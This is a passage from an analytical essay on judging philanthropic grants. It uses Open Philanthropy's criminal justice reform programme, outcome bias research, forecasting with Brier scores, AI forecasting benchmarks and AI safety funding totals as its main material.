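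(prison-years averted × $50,000) ÷ 100 > size of the grant

At $500 per prison-year, a $1 million grant therefore had to avert at least 2,000 prison-years, before discounting for the chance of failure and shared credit. If the campaign had a 20% chance of success and the grant deserved half the credit, a successful campaign would have to avert 20,000 prison-years.

The funder arrived at the factor of 100 by comparing US grants with giving cash to very poor people. Average income in the United States was about 100 times that of people who received cash from the charity GiveDirectly, so the funder assumed that a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to them. A US grant whose benefits were less than 100 times its cost would therefore have done more good as cash for those recipients.

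In 2019 Open Philanthropy decided this standard was probably too low, because GiveWell had found health charities that it thought were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash and that still needed money. *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* suggested a new bar, with benefits worth roughly 1,000 times the cost. A $1 million grant would then have to avert 20,000 prison-years.

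The programme as a whole would not have met the new bar even if it had matched the very successful campaign imagined in 2014 and deserved all the credit. To justify $200 million, the grants would have had to avert 4 million prison-years, or about 3 million years if a third of them were in jail. The imagined campaign would have averted 2.2 million.

The funder also examined rough estimates for 33 of its larger grants in US policy and science. All 33 passed the old bar, but only eight passed the new one, and more than half the money in those eight went to one malaria research grant. The estimates were probably too optimistic, because the staff who made them already wanted to recommend the grants. In a 2020 interview that Sempere quotes, Cockburn estimated that the criminal justice work was worth about 250 times its cost, though she thought the true value was higher.

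Coefficient Giving announced another change to its bar in July 2026, lowering it from about 2,000 to about 1,000, mainly because it expected more money to be available in future (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). A grant can therefore fail in one year and pass in another even if it achieves the same amount.

### Does releasing people increase crime?

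When Cockburn joined, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher David Roodman to investigate whether its grantees' success might increase crime. In *Reasonable Doubt* (2017), Roodman concluded that releasing people through modest changes from current US policy has about zero net effect on crime outside prison.

Roodman reached this estimate by separating three effects:

- Before prison, the threat of a longer sentence may deter people. At most, sentences 10% longer seemed to cut crime by about 1%.
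- During prison, people can't commit crimes outside. When California reduced imprisonment for less serious offences in 2011, each person-year averted led to about 6.7 more property crimes.
- After prison, people often commit more crime than they would have after a shorter stay. In four of the five studies that measured both, this at least cancelled out the crime prevented during the sentence.

Roodman also reran eight of the three dozen or so studies and found significant problems in seven. Because the conclusion was uncertain, Roodman built the strongest case against it, in which each year of incarceration averted would cause $22,000 to $92,000 worth of crime. The benefits of each year averted, mostly taxpayer savings and the value of freedom, came to about $92,000, so reform would roughly break even at worst.

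Roodman worked for a funder that had already hired someone to reduce incarceration, but he published the data, the code and the opposing case. The more serious limitation is that most of the studies measured the effects of small changes over a few years. They can't rule out Sempere's objection that much lighter sentences nationwide could gradually make crime more attractive.

Even if Roodman is right about the net effect on crime, the timing is bad for reformers. When a state releases people early, any extra thefts happen in the next year or two, while the reduction in reoffending comes later. Voters may therefore see the harm before the benefits, and an elected prosecutor with a four-year term could lose office over a policy that would eventually have reduced crime.

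### A review dated 31 December 2019

Most of the visible signs were good. Voters in Chicago and Durham, North Carolina, had elected prosecutors who promised to jail fewer people, and San Francisco voters had done the same in November. New York's city council had voted to close the jails on Rikers Island, and a New York State law ending cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies would take effect the next day. President Trump had signed a federal sentencing reform a year earlier. Open Philanthropy estimated, with little confidence, that private funders were spending about $250 million a year to reduce adult incarceration. In 2014 it had found less than $60 million a year, even with a broader definition.

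The funder's own strategy also contained warnings. Cockburn had seen new legislators in two states erase a reform when nobody was left to fight for it. She had often seen groups settle for weak reforms so that they had something to report to their funders. She wrote that the political window "may close". In California, a measure to reverse parts of an earlier sentencing reform had already qualified for the 2020 ballot.

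A reviewer who applied the new bar would have started to withdraw, even though the movement was winning elections and attracting support from both parties, which would have justified renewing the grants on political grounds alone. The reviewer could reasonably have given the main grantees a few years' notice, looked for other donors, and spent more of the remaining money on defending laws already passed. The reviewer should also have asked for an estimate of how many prison-years the grants had averted so far and for regular polling on whether voters associated reform with crime, both of which were missing from the published strategy.

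Open Philanthropy withdrew slowly from criminal justice reform. Sempere calculates that about half of the $200 million came after the 2019 post, including multi-year grants of $10 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice and $7.8 million to the Justice Collaborative. The funder had promised key partners at least a year of further support if it withdrew, which may explain some of the later grants. In November 2021 it turned the programme into Just Impact and gave it about $50 million. Outside donors have added an uncertain amount.

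Open Philanthropy said it left criminal justice reform because it saw better opportunities abroad. It praised the team for influencing the field and contributing to "some notable wins", but did not estimate how many prison-years the grants averted. The exit is therefore more evidence about the alternatives than about whether the grants had worked.

### What became of the wins

| Early win | What happened later |
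|---|---|
| California's Proposition 47 (2014) turned several drug and theft felonies into misdemeanours | Voters rejected a rollback in 2020, then reversed parts of it with Proposition 36 in 2024 |
| Kim Foxx elected prosecutor in Chicago (2016) | Won again in 2020 and did not run in 2024; her successor took a tougher line |
| Satana Deberry elected in Durham (2018) | Won again in 2022 |
| Chesa Boudin elected in San Francisco (2019) | Voters recalled him in June 2022 |
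| George Gascón elected in Los Angeles (2020) | Lost by about 20 points in November 2024 |
| New York limits cash bail (2019) | Legislators gave judges more discretion in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but kept much of the law |
| New York City votes to close Rikers (2019) | The jails are still open, and their replacements are years late |
| Illinois votes to end cash bail (2021) | The law took effect in September 2023 after a court challenge |

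The grants' role in these wins varied. Proposition 47 passed before Cockburn was hired. According to Open Philanthropy, a California group's sister organisation ran that campaign, and the group's leaders later founded the Alliance for Safety and Justice with the programme's support. The programme funded groups that worked on several of the other wins, but nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of its contribution to any of them.

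Some reform prosecutors regained or kept office despite the reversals. Florida's governor suspended two reform prosecutors, but voters in Orlando returned one of them, Monique Worrell, to office in 2024. Philadelphia re-elected Larry Krasner, one of the best-known reform prosecutors, in 2025.

Proposition 36 was the clearest defeat, because about 68% of California voters supported it. It allows prosecutors to charge some repeat thefts and drug offences as felonies again. But by then Proposition 47 had been in force for ten years, which is how long the funder had assumed in 2014 that a reform would last. A year after Proposition 47 passed, California's prisons and jails held about 13,000 fewer people, according to Open Philanthropy. If that difference had lasted for the whole decade, it would have averted about 130,000 years of incarceration, worth at least $65 million in grants under the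 original rule, even though voters later reversed part of the law.

Nationally, the number of people in prisons and jails fell from 2.2 million in 2012 to about 1.8 million in 2022. That exceeds the 10% fall the funder had hoped for, but much of it came during the pandemic, when courts slowed and jails released people to limit infections. The prison population then rose in 2022 and 2023. Without an estimate of what would have happened anyway, we can't judge from the national total whether the programme succeeded.

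### Did reform prosecutors increase crime?

The later research is mixed, but it doesn't support the claim that these prosecutors caused a large rise in violence. Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey (2023) studied nonviolent misdemeanour cases in the Boston area, where chance largely determined whether a case went to a more lenient or a stricter prosecutor. In borderline cases, people whose charges were dropped were 53% less likely to face a new criminal complaint within two years than those who were prosecuted.

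This is good evidence about borderline defendants in minor cases, but it can't show how a whole city responds when people learn that a prosecutor will no longer charge certain offences. In a separate comparison of 35 places that had elected reform prosecutors, the same researchers found no significant effect on local crime, though their estimates were imprecise.

Nick Petersen, Ojmarrh Mitchell and Shi Yan (2024) compared the 100 largest US counties from 2000 to 2020 and estimated that property crime was about 7% higher under progressive prosecutors than it would otherwise have been. They found no significant increase in violent crime. Counties that elect such prosecutors differ from others in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a study based on random assignment of cases, but it measures effects on the whole community.

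Both sets of findings can be true. Dropping a charge may help the person charged while making minor theft slightly more attractive to others. If so, Roodman's estimate of zero may be a little too favourable for some of the policies the programme supported.

### Sempere's estimate

In 2022 Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argued that the programme had been a poor use of money compared with global health. Sempere based this argument on a model of a national campaign to reduce incarceration, which measured benefits in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health.

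| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| People incarcerated | 1.5 to 2.5 million |
| Reduction if the campaign succeeds | 25% to 75% |
| Harm from a year in prison | 0.2 to 6 QALYs |
| Time by which the campaign speeds up reform | 5 to 50 years |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% |
| Share of the effect due to the grants | 50% to 100% |
| Total cost | $2 billion to $20 billion |

Sempere first reported an average cost of $76,000 per QALY, then corrected it to $8,160 after readers objected to how the average had been calculated. The right method is to divide the average cost by the average benefit, because averaging the cost-per-QALY ratios gives far too much weight to cases in which the money achieves almost nothing. Suppose a $10 million campaign is equally likely to produce 10,000 QALYs or 100. The cost per QALY is $1,000 in the good case and $100,000 in the bad one, which gives an average of $50,500.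 But a funder who paid for many such campaigns would get an average of 5,050 QALYs from each, at a cost of about $1,980 per QALY.

Sempere's conclusion still held after the correction, though by a smaller margin. By the same method, GiveDirectly, which gives people cash, cost $690 per QALY, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, cost $245. The national campaign was about 12 times as expensive as cash and 33 times as expensive as bednets. The range for criminal justice, $1,300 to $290,000, did not overlap with the range for bednets, $90 to $800.

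A separate model for closing Rikers was much more favourable. The corrected result was $837 per QALY, assuming a campaign costing $5 million to $15 million with a 7% to 50% chance of success. That is close enough to GiveDirectly's $690 that a small change in the assumptions could reverse their ranking.

Some of the inputs favored reform. The model assumed that a person could lose up to six QALYs for each year in prison, but by the usual definition the loss can't exceed one unless prison is worse than death. If the loss is half a QALY, the national campaign's figure rises from $8,160 to about $30,500. Sempere also left out several benefits and harms, and tried to add two of them, taxpayer savings and new crimes, only in a rough appendix.

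The main disagreement is about the cost of averting a year in prison. Sempere's inputs imply about $15,000 per prison-year, 30 times the $500 maximum in Open Philanthropy's original rule. At that price, averting the 130,000 prison-years that Proposition 47 may have averted would have cost about $2 billion, and the campaign cost a tiny fraction of that. This shows that a well-chosen state campaign can cost far less per prison-year averted than the model assumes for a national one, though Proposition 47 was unusually successful and so can't tell us the average cost.

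The model shows that a multibillion-dollar national campaign with a small chance of success would be less cost-effective than bednets. It is much weaker evidence about the actual grants, because none of its inputs came from their results. The funder's own estimate of the later grants' benefits, at 250 times the cost, is better evidence against them because the person who made it had every reason to be favourable.

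### The reply: a movement needs a different test

A critic who replied a few months later thought Sempere was wrong to judge the programme by its cost per QALY in its early years, because it was trying to change public opinion and build institutions that would make later reforms cheaper. The critic compared the programme with the conservative John M. Olin Foundation, which spent about $370 million over several decades building support for free-market ideas in American law. That work would also have been hard to justify by counting results in its first ten years.

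This argument is partly right. Early grants can create leaders and organisations whose effects come much later, and a count of laws passed by 2021 wouldn't include those effects. But a funder still has to choose between a movement and bednets, which requires some estimate of what the movement will eventually achieve. Sempere's model already included large reforms and changes lasting up to 50 years. The critic gave good reasons to question the model's estimates of probability and cost, but no good reason to stop comparing movements with options like bednets. The Olin Foundation is a famous success, and we don't know how many similar efforts failed.

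The critic's own complaint was that the programme spent too little on public safety. Voters who came to associate reform with crime might turn against it for a decade or more. To test this, the critic sorted 395 grants worth $151 million, leaving out the grant to Just Impact. The table shows the four largest purposes in each of three groups:

| Group | Four largest purposes | Total |
|---|---|---|
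| Getting people out of jail or prison | Decarceration, prosecutors, sentencing, bail | $123.6 million |
| Advocacy | Prison conditions, voting rights, movement-building, human rights | $81.0 million |
| Public safety | Alternatives to prison, re-entry, support for affected people, victims | $80.7 million |

These totals add up to $285 million, nearly twice the value of the grants, so much of the money must have been counted more than once. One person did all the sorting in seven hours, or about a minute per grant. The figures therefore support only the rough conclusion that the programme emphasised releasing people more than preventing crime. They do not show that spending the money differently would have prevented a backlash.

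The critic proposed a useful test of whether the public came to believe that reform makes people safer. By that test, the movement was losing ground after 2020. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought the justice system was not tough enough rose from 41% in 2020 to 58% in 2023, before falling to 48% in 2024. The vote for Proposition 36 also suggested that the movement had lost ground. A funder that accepts the movement-building defence should also accept this evidence against it.

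### Was the backlash foreseeable?

Open Philanthropy could have seen that a backlash was likely at some point. It had chosen the cause partly because crime was low, so it knew that a rise in crime would make reform harder. In a November 2014 survey of the field, it noted that prosecutors, sheriffs and some victims' groups opposed reform, and that the public and policymakers respected their opinions. By 2019 Cockburn had seen two states reverse course.

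If a funder in 2015 had put the chance of a serious rise in crime at only 5% a year, the chance of at least one over ten years would have been about 40%. A movement that needed ten years or more should have had a plan for one, which could have included money to defend laws, spokespeople whom worried voters trusted, and prosecutors prepared to change a policy that was going badly.

Murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020, during a pandemic and a national conflict over policing. Nobody could reasonably have predicted those particular events. A fair review could blame the funder for relying on public attitudes that a shock of this kind was likely to change, but not for failing to foresee its date or size.

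### How much of the backlash did the grants cause?

The grants probably caused little of the rise in crime. Murder increased across the country, including in places with traditional prosecutors, and by 2024 the national rate was back to about its 2019 level. The highest credible estimate discussed above was that the prosecutors raised property crime by 7%, and the programme was only one of many reasons those prosecutors won.

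The programme's effect on politics is harder to judge. Voters who were angry about crime could remove prosecutors such as Boudin, even though he had no control over housing, drug treatment or the police. If the grants helped elect such prosecutors, they also helped give those voters someone to vote against. But Proposition 36 reversed parts of a law that predated most of the programme. Retail theft, open drug use and the spread of fentanyl would have given the proposition's supporters a strong message even if Open Philanthropy had never funded criminal justice reform.

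A funder should take the same share of the blame for a backlash as it takes of the credit for the win that provoked it. Suppose a new law averts 5,000 prison-years a year for four years, and the backlash then adds 2,000 a year for five years. The net gain is 10,000 prison-years. If the funder deserves a tenth of the credit, its share is 1,000, which would justify a grant of $500,000 under the original rule or $50,000 under the later one. Ignoring the backlash would double both grants.

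Nobody has published this calculation for the programme. I would need the funder's own files to assess the evidence, because the public record shows where the money went but rarely what the grantees changed.

### Pew's more conservative strategy

Pew's project promised what state politicians already wanted: to protect public safety, hold offenders accountable and control the cost of prisons (GiveWell, *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, 2014). Pew worked mainly with state governments and usually looked for a powerful politician to champion the reform before agreeing to help. It concentrated on conservatives because it assumed most liberals were already in favour.

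Texas became the model for other states. In 2007 a Republican and a Democrat in its legislature won about $240 million for drug treatment and other alternatives to new prisons, and the state avoided much of the prison building it had expected to need. Conservatives from Texas then toured other states to argue that reform fit conservative values, and by the end of 2010 prominent Republicans had signed a joint statement of principles called Right on Crime. A conservative legislator could support a bill modeled on Texas's without appearing soft on crime.

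Cockburn's programme had different priorities. By the critic's count, it gave almost as much to city work ($24 million) as to state work ($29 million), and it put former prisoners and their families in the lead. However, it also supported some conservatives and crime victims' organisations.

A funder could have seen the advantages of Pew's approach in 2014. It had produced laws in many states, and a party is less likely to attack a reform that its own leaders proposed. But Pew forecast 5% to 25% fewer prisoners, well short of the change Cockburn wanted, and these were forecasts rather than measured results. Pew also chose states that already had a champion for reform, so some of them might have passed one without its help.

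Conservative support did not guarantee that a law would last, either. Louisiana passed a large package of reforms in 2017 with technical help from Pew and votes from both parties. In 2024, under a new Republican governor, the legislature ended parole for most people who committed crimes from that August onwards and required them to serve at least 85% of their sentences. Cockburn had warned of something close to this, that a reform could disappear once the politicians who had passed it were gone. To find out which strategy produces longer-lasting laws, a researcher would need to follow laws of both kinds, passed in similar states in the same years, and count the prison-years each averted before legislators or voters reversed it.

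## Judging the decision separately from the result

A funder makes a good decision when it chooses the best available option, given what it knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. The quality of the decision depends on how much the funder could gain or lose and how likely each result was, not on which result happened. Counting the prison-years each reform averted would show which laws lasted, but not whether a funder had been right to pay for them.

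Suppose a grant costs $1 million and would produce benefits worth $50 million if a law passed because of it. With a 10% chance of success, the grant is worth $5 million on average, so making it is a good decision. With a 1% chance, it is worth $500,000, and making it is a bad one. The table shows what would happen on average to 100 grants of each kind:

| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision (10% chance) | 10 grants: a sound bet pays off | 90 grants: bad luck |
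| Bad decision (1% chance) | 1 grant: good luck | 99 grants: a poor bet loses |

Someone who knew only the results would learn a lot about the decision from a success but almost nothing from a failure. Good decisions led to 10 of the 11 successes, but also to 90 (48%) of the 189 failures. Even a success can mislead if the funder overestimated what the law was worth. If the benefits were only $5 million, a 10% chance of them would not justify spending $1 million, whether or not the law passed.

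### The experiments on outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what we know about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, demonstrated it in five experiments. In the first, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose doctor decided to go ahead with a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the risk in both cases and were told to judge the thinking behind the decision.

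Medical stories leave room for doubt about what the doctor knew, so another experiment used simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. People also thought better of his choice to take the $200 if they learned that the gamble would have lost.

The last experiment is the closest to a decision about renewing a grant. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card would win them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the other. Switching made sense after a loss, because a black card suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards, and made less sense after a win. But the students preferred the luckier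 classmate to the one who had reasoned better. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a larger gap than in the original. Even the few participants who said results should not count rated successful decisions higher. But most thought results should count, so many were applying a standard they believed in. The study also used only one medical story. They cite evidence from outside the laboratory that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative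 one. A funder who abandons a campaign because a bill fell two votes short may be making the same mistake.

### When "it was a good bet" is only an excuse

If failure doesn't prove that a decision was bad, a funder can call every failed grant a good bet. Baron and Hershey explain that an evaluator who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can still fairly use the result as a clue, especially if the decision maker has a reason to mislead. Outsiders judging a foundation are usually in this position, so they can reasonably hold a long run of failures against a funder that never showed them its reasons.

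Even an honest funder can't solve this by explaining its reasons afterwards. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, found that people who learned how an event had turned out judged that result more likely. They also overestimated what they would have known without being told, and were mostly unaware that their views had changed. A programme officer who sincerely remembers having doubts about a failed campaign may have had very few at the time.

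With a dated record, a funder doesn't have to rely on memory. The record should give the chance of success, the main reasons for that figure, the best alternative use of the money, and what would change the funder's mind. Suppose a funder writes "10%" beside each of 40 grants and all of them fail. If the grants were independent and the figure was right, this would happen only 1.5% of the time, so the funder was very probably too optimistic. Without the record, the funder could say it had always put the chance at 2%, in which case 40 failures would happen 45% of the time and be unremarkable.

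The probability a funder wrote down may have been unreasonable even at the time. The best check on a single grant is a forecast someone else made at the same time from the same information.

Foundations now talk more about learning than about evaluation. Brown's *The Unfinished Work of Choosing Well* reports that "learning" appeared in nearly two-thirds of evaluation staff titles in a 2023 survey, up from one in five in 2015. Brown welcomes the change but thinks the field still pays too little attention to how funders make judgments. Dated forecasts would help funders learn and examine how they make judgments, because funders could see which of their beliefs had been wrong.

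### Milestones with probabilities

Grantees can make forecasts too. Before the money arrives, the funder and grantee agree on a short list of milestones, and the grantee gives each one a probability. Once a year they record which milestones have happened and keep the missed ones on the list. An adviser to large donors, whose firm sells help with such plans, estimates that this takes a grantee about half a day.

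In 2025 the firm worked with a climate advocacy group on a list that included the four milestones below. The forecasts are real, but the results are invented to show how scoring works:

| Milestone | Forecast | Invented result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the US Energy Department's loan subsidy and other funding | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
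| Get a bill on measuring industrial emissions through the House | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Pass a bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy projects | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |

The last column is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For the first milestone, that is (0.25 − 0)², or 0.0625. The average of the four is the Brier score, here 0.096. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

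A grantee gets its best expected Brier score (lower is better) by reporting the probability it actually believes. If it believes a milestone has a 60% chance, it can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and 0.33 by claiming 90%.

The score of 0.096 is the best these four forecasts could have earned, because both milestones given more than a 50% chance happened and both given less did not. If the probabilities were exactly right and the milestones independent, that would happen only 23% of the time and the average score would be about 0.20, so much of the good score would be luck. Scores also depend on how hard the milestones are to predict. A grantee that promises only things it is 95% sure of can expect a score below 0.05, so a funder shouldn't use Brier scores to rank grantees with different lists of milestones.

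Stating the probabilities also makes it easier to see how ambitious a grantee is. If everything on the list is 95% likely, the funder should ask whether any of it matters. The funder can also see when the staff who must do the work think most of an impressive list has only a 10% chance of happening.

As with early signs, a fixed list helps mainly by preventing selective reporting. The same adviser describes a grantee that reported making 20 policy recommendations and disclosed only when pressed that about four had been even partly carried out. Reporting only successes can mislead just as much when the successes are important. Suppose a group pursues eight independent milestones, each with a 15% chance of success. It will achieve at least one 73% of the time. A group half as likely to achieve each milestone will still achieve at least one 46% of the time. Knowing that a group achieved at least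 one milestone is therefore weak evidence that it is the better of the two, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

Some of the climate group's milestones were harder to score than others. It gave a 75% chance that, if the permitting law failed, the group would have "groundwork laid" for the next Congress, provided Democrats controlled the House. The condition is clear, and the forecast is void if it isn't met. But the funder and grantee could easily disagree about whether the group had laid the groundwork. They should decide beforehand what would count, such as a published draft with sponsors from both parties, and who will judge it.

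A milestone also doesn't show what the grant contributed. The funder could ask for the chance of each milestone with and without the grant, but it can only score the forecast for the option it chose.

### How many forecasts it takes

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a grantee makes ten independent forecasts at 20%, the chance that none of the events happens is 11% if the forecasts were right, and 35% if the true probability of each event was only 10%. Ten failures therefore favour the lower figure by about 3 to 1, which is a reason to ask questions but not to conclude that the grantee exaggerates.

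If each milestone really had a 20% chance of success, 21 failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. But few grantees have 21 milestones, and most of those would depend on the same elections. A large funder can gather enough forecasts across all its grants to check their accuracy. The best documented example is Open Philanthropy, which began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*.

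### Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analysed 2,850 predictions that staff made when recommending grants. One gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. Another gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew the grant. By March 2022, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

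The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, except for those made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight of these, but if each had been 95% likely, the chance of three or more failing would have been less than 1%, so the staff were probably overconfident.

The overall Brier score was 0.217. About half the events happened, so giving every event that same probability would have scored about 0.25. The staff did only a little better, even though they were well calibrated. They lacked resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who says 50% about every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but can't predict how any of them will land. Prieto notes that staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, and is unsure whether better resolution would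 be worth the extra time.

The study has several limits:

- The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could interpret an unclear result generously.
- About 45% of the predictions that were ready had no true or false score. Staff often wait until a grant comes up for renewal, so the scored predictions may not be typical.
- The analysis was exploratory, meaning that Prieto chose what to test after seeing the data.

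Only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away. Accuracy did not clearly get worse with time, but staff may have made long-range predictions only about outcomes that seemed easy to foresee. A movement-building grant depends most on the forecast that is hardest to check, such as the chance of a new law within ten years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from older forecasts of this kind, partly because forecasters often stated them too vaguely to score. The staff predictions therefore show that grantmakers can make sensible forecasts about the next year or two, but not that they know which movements will eventually succeed.

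### Red teams, bets and forecasts about strategy

Good forecasts about individual grants don't help if the whole programme is a mistake. Sempere complained that Open Philanthropy's staff made predictions about particular criminal justice grants but not about the larger decision to stay in the field. He also thought they used predictions more to learn afterwards than to decide beforehand.

One of his remedies was to pay red teams, people whose job is to find the best case against a plan. The funder would offer a prize for the best criticism and a larger one for criticism that changed its plans. This is cheap compared with a large programme. But an independent judge should award the prize, because a funder that decides whether criticism changed its plans can save money and embarrassment by saying no. Critics who hope for a grant from the same funder may also hold back.

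Sempere also suggested having outsiders bet real money on questions such as whether the funder would regret entering a field, so that people who noticed a mistake would have a reason to say so. He thought the most practical version in 2018 would have been for the funder to state a probability of success and let trusted advisers bet against it.

For example, a funder says there is a 70% chance that it will judge a grant worthwhile in ten years. An adviser who thinks the chance is only 40% can put up $30, which becomes $100 if the funder decides the grant wasn't worthwhile. By the adviser's estimate, the bet returns $60 on average. But $30 invested at 5% a year would grow to about $49 in that time without any risk, so the bet is less attractive than it looks. The funder could fix this by investing the stakes and paying the winner the interest too.

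Sempere himself listed several other objections. Running such bets on many grants would take a lot of work, and a funder with that much staff time might have noticed its mistake anyway. People could manipulate a public market if they knew it influenced the funder's decisions. An adviser who had bet against a grant would have a reason to want it to fail, and perhaps to give bad advice.

Another problem is that the funder would often decide who won the bets. If a bet is about whether the funder will regret a grant, the result depends partly on whether the funder will admit a mistake. A stubborn funder would take its advisers' money and learn nothing. An outside panel could settle the bets instead, using criteria the funder had published beforehand.

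In 2022 Sempere also noted that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were mostly illegal in the United States. They have since become a multibillion-dollar industry, but a foundation still might not be able to run one lawfully. Forecasts with no money at stake avoid the legal difficulty and most of the bad incentives. Until recently, getting good forecasts meant paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each question.

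### Whether AI makes independent forecasts cheap

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on the questions used in public tests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The choice of system still matters, because a team of all 274 AI entrants did much worse than the ten best.

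The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a separate benchmark. The institute hadn't collected new forecasts from the human experts since 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew the view he had held a year earlier, that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the test results support his new view.

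The forecasts cost very little. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked one AI system about a new philanthropic project to end the common cold and similar infections. It took five minutes and cost $8 to get an estimate, which was a 7% chance that the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. A second system put the chance at 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster put it at 5% to 10%. At $8 each, three forecasts for each of ten milestones would cost $240, so a funder making a $1 million grant has no financial reason to go without them.

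But agreement among the three doesn't show that they are right. They probably relied on much of the same published information, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

Grant milestones may also be harder to forecast than the test questions. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that on questions where forecasters could see a market price, 442 of 527 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. A clause in a state bill usually has no market price, and an AI system has no access to a senator's private promises unless the funder provides that information.

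A funder can also undermine these forecasts by asking several times and keeping the answer it likes. It should decide on the question's wording, the AI systems and the number of attempts beforehand, then save every answer with its date and reasoning. Bright Line Watch, a project that monitors American democracy, provides a useful example in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It publishes forecasts from experts, a forecasting community and three AI systems side by side, and includes the AI systems' reasons.

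The funder should also decide in advance how much weight to give the forecasts, because otherwise it can dismiss any forecast it dislikes. For example, Alexander asked the two systems how likely a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI was, a goal on which his movement was spending heavily. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He set these numbers aside because he thought the systems weren't good at predicting such an unusual event, though he admitted this was "a bad look". He may be right about the systems, since nobody has tested them much on rare events many years away.

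A 1% chance of a treaty wouldn't prove that the spending was a mistake either. That depends on what the treaty would be worth and how much the money raises its chances. Forecasting systems can estimate the second, and Astral Codex Ten reports that one company has added a feature for questions of this kind. But we can't check how accurate such estimates have been, because we never see what would have happened to the same campaign without the grant.

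## What AI safety policy funding has to show so far

Grants for AI safety policy are meant to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes severe harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over AI systems. Funders can't observe disasters that were prevented, so they have to judge the grants by interim outcomes such as laws, votes, polls and elections. Enough of these have accumulated since 2024 for a first look.

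### Who is paying

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or make grants, covers 11 funders. Its figures are for AI safety as a whole, including technical research:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
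| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million or more |

These funders' totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The totals are rough because the funders sometimes give to one another and several figures are guesses. For example, the figure for Longview is double what it moved in the first half of the year.

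Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is somewhat lower. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. These totals don't separate policy from research and training, so outsiders can't compare policy results with what they cost.

Grantmaking has also become faster. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation. A recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, tells applicants they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Speed makes sense if transformative AI may be only a few years away, as the funder believes. But a quick decision usually leaves less written reasoning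 for later reviewers to examine.

Much more money may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, let alone policy, and the founders' pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

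### Donors who depend on the same share prices

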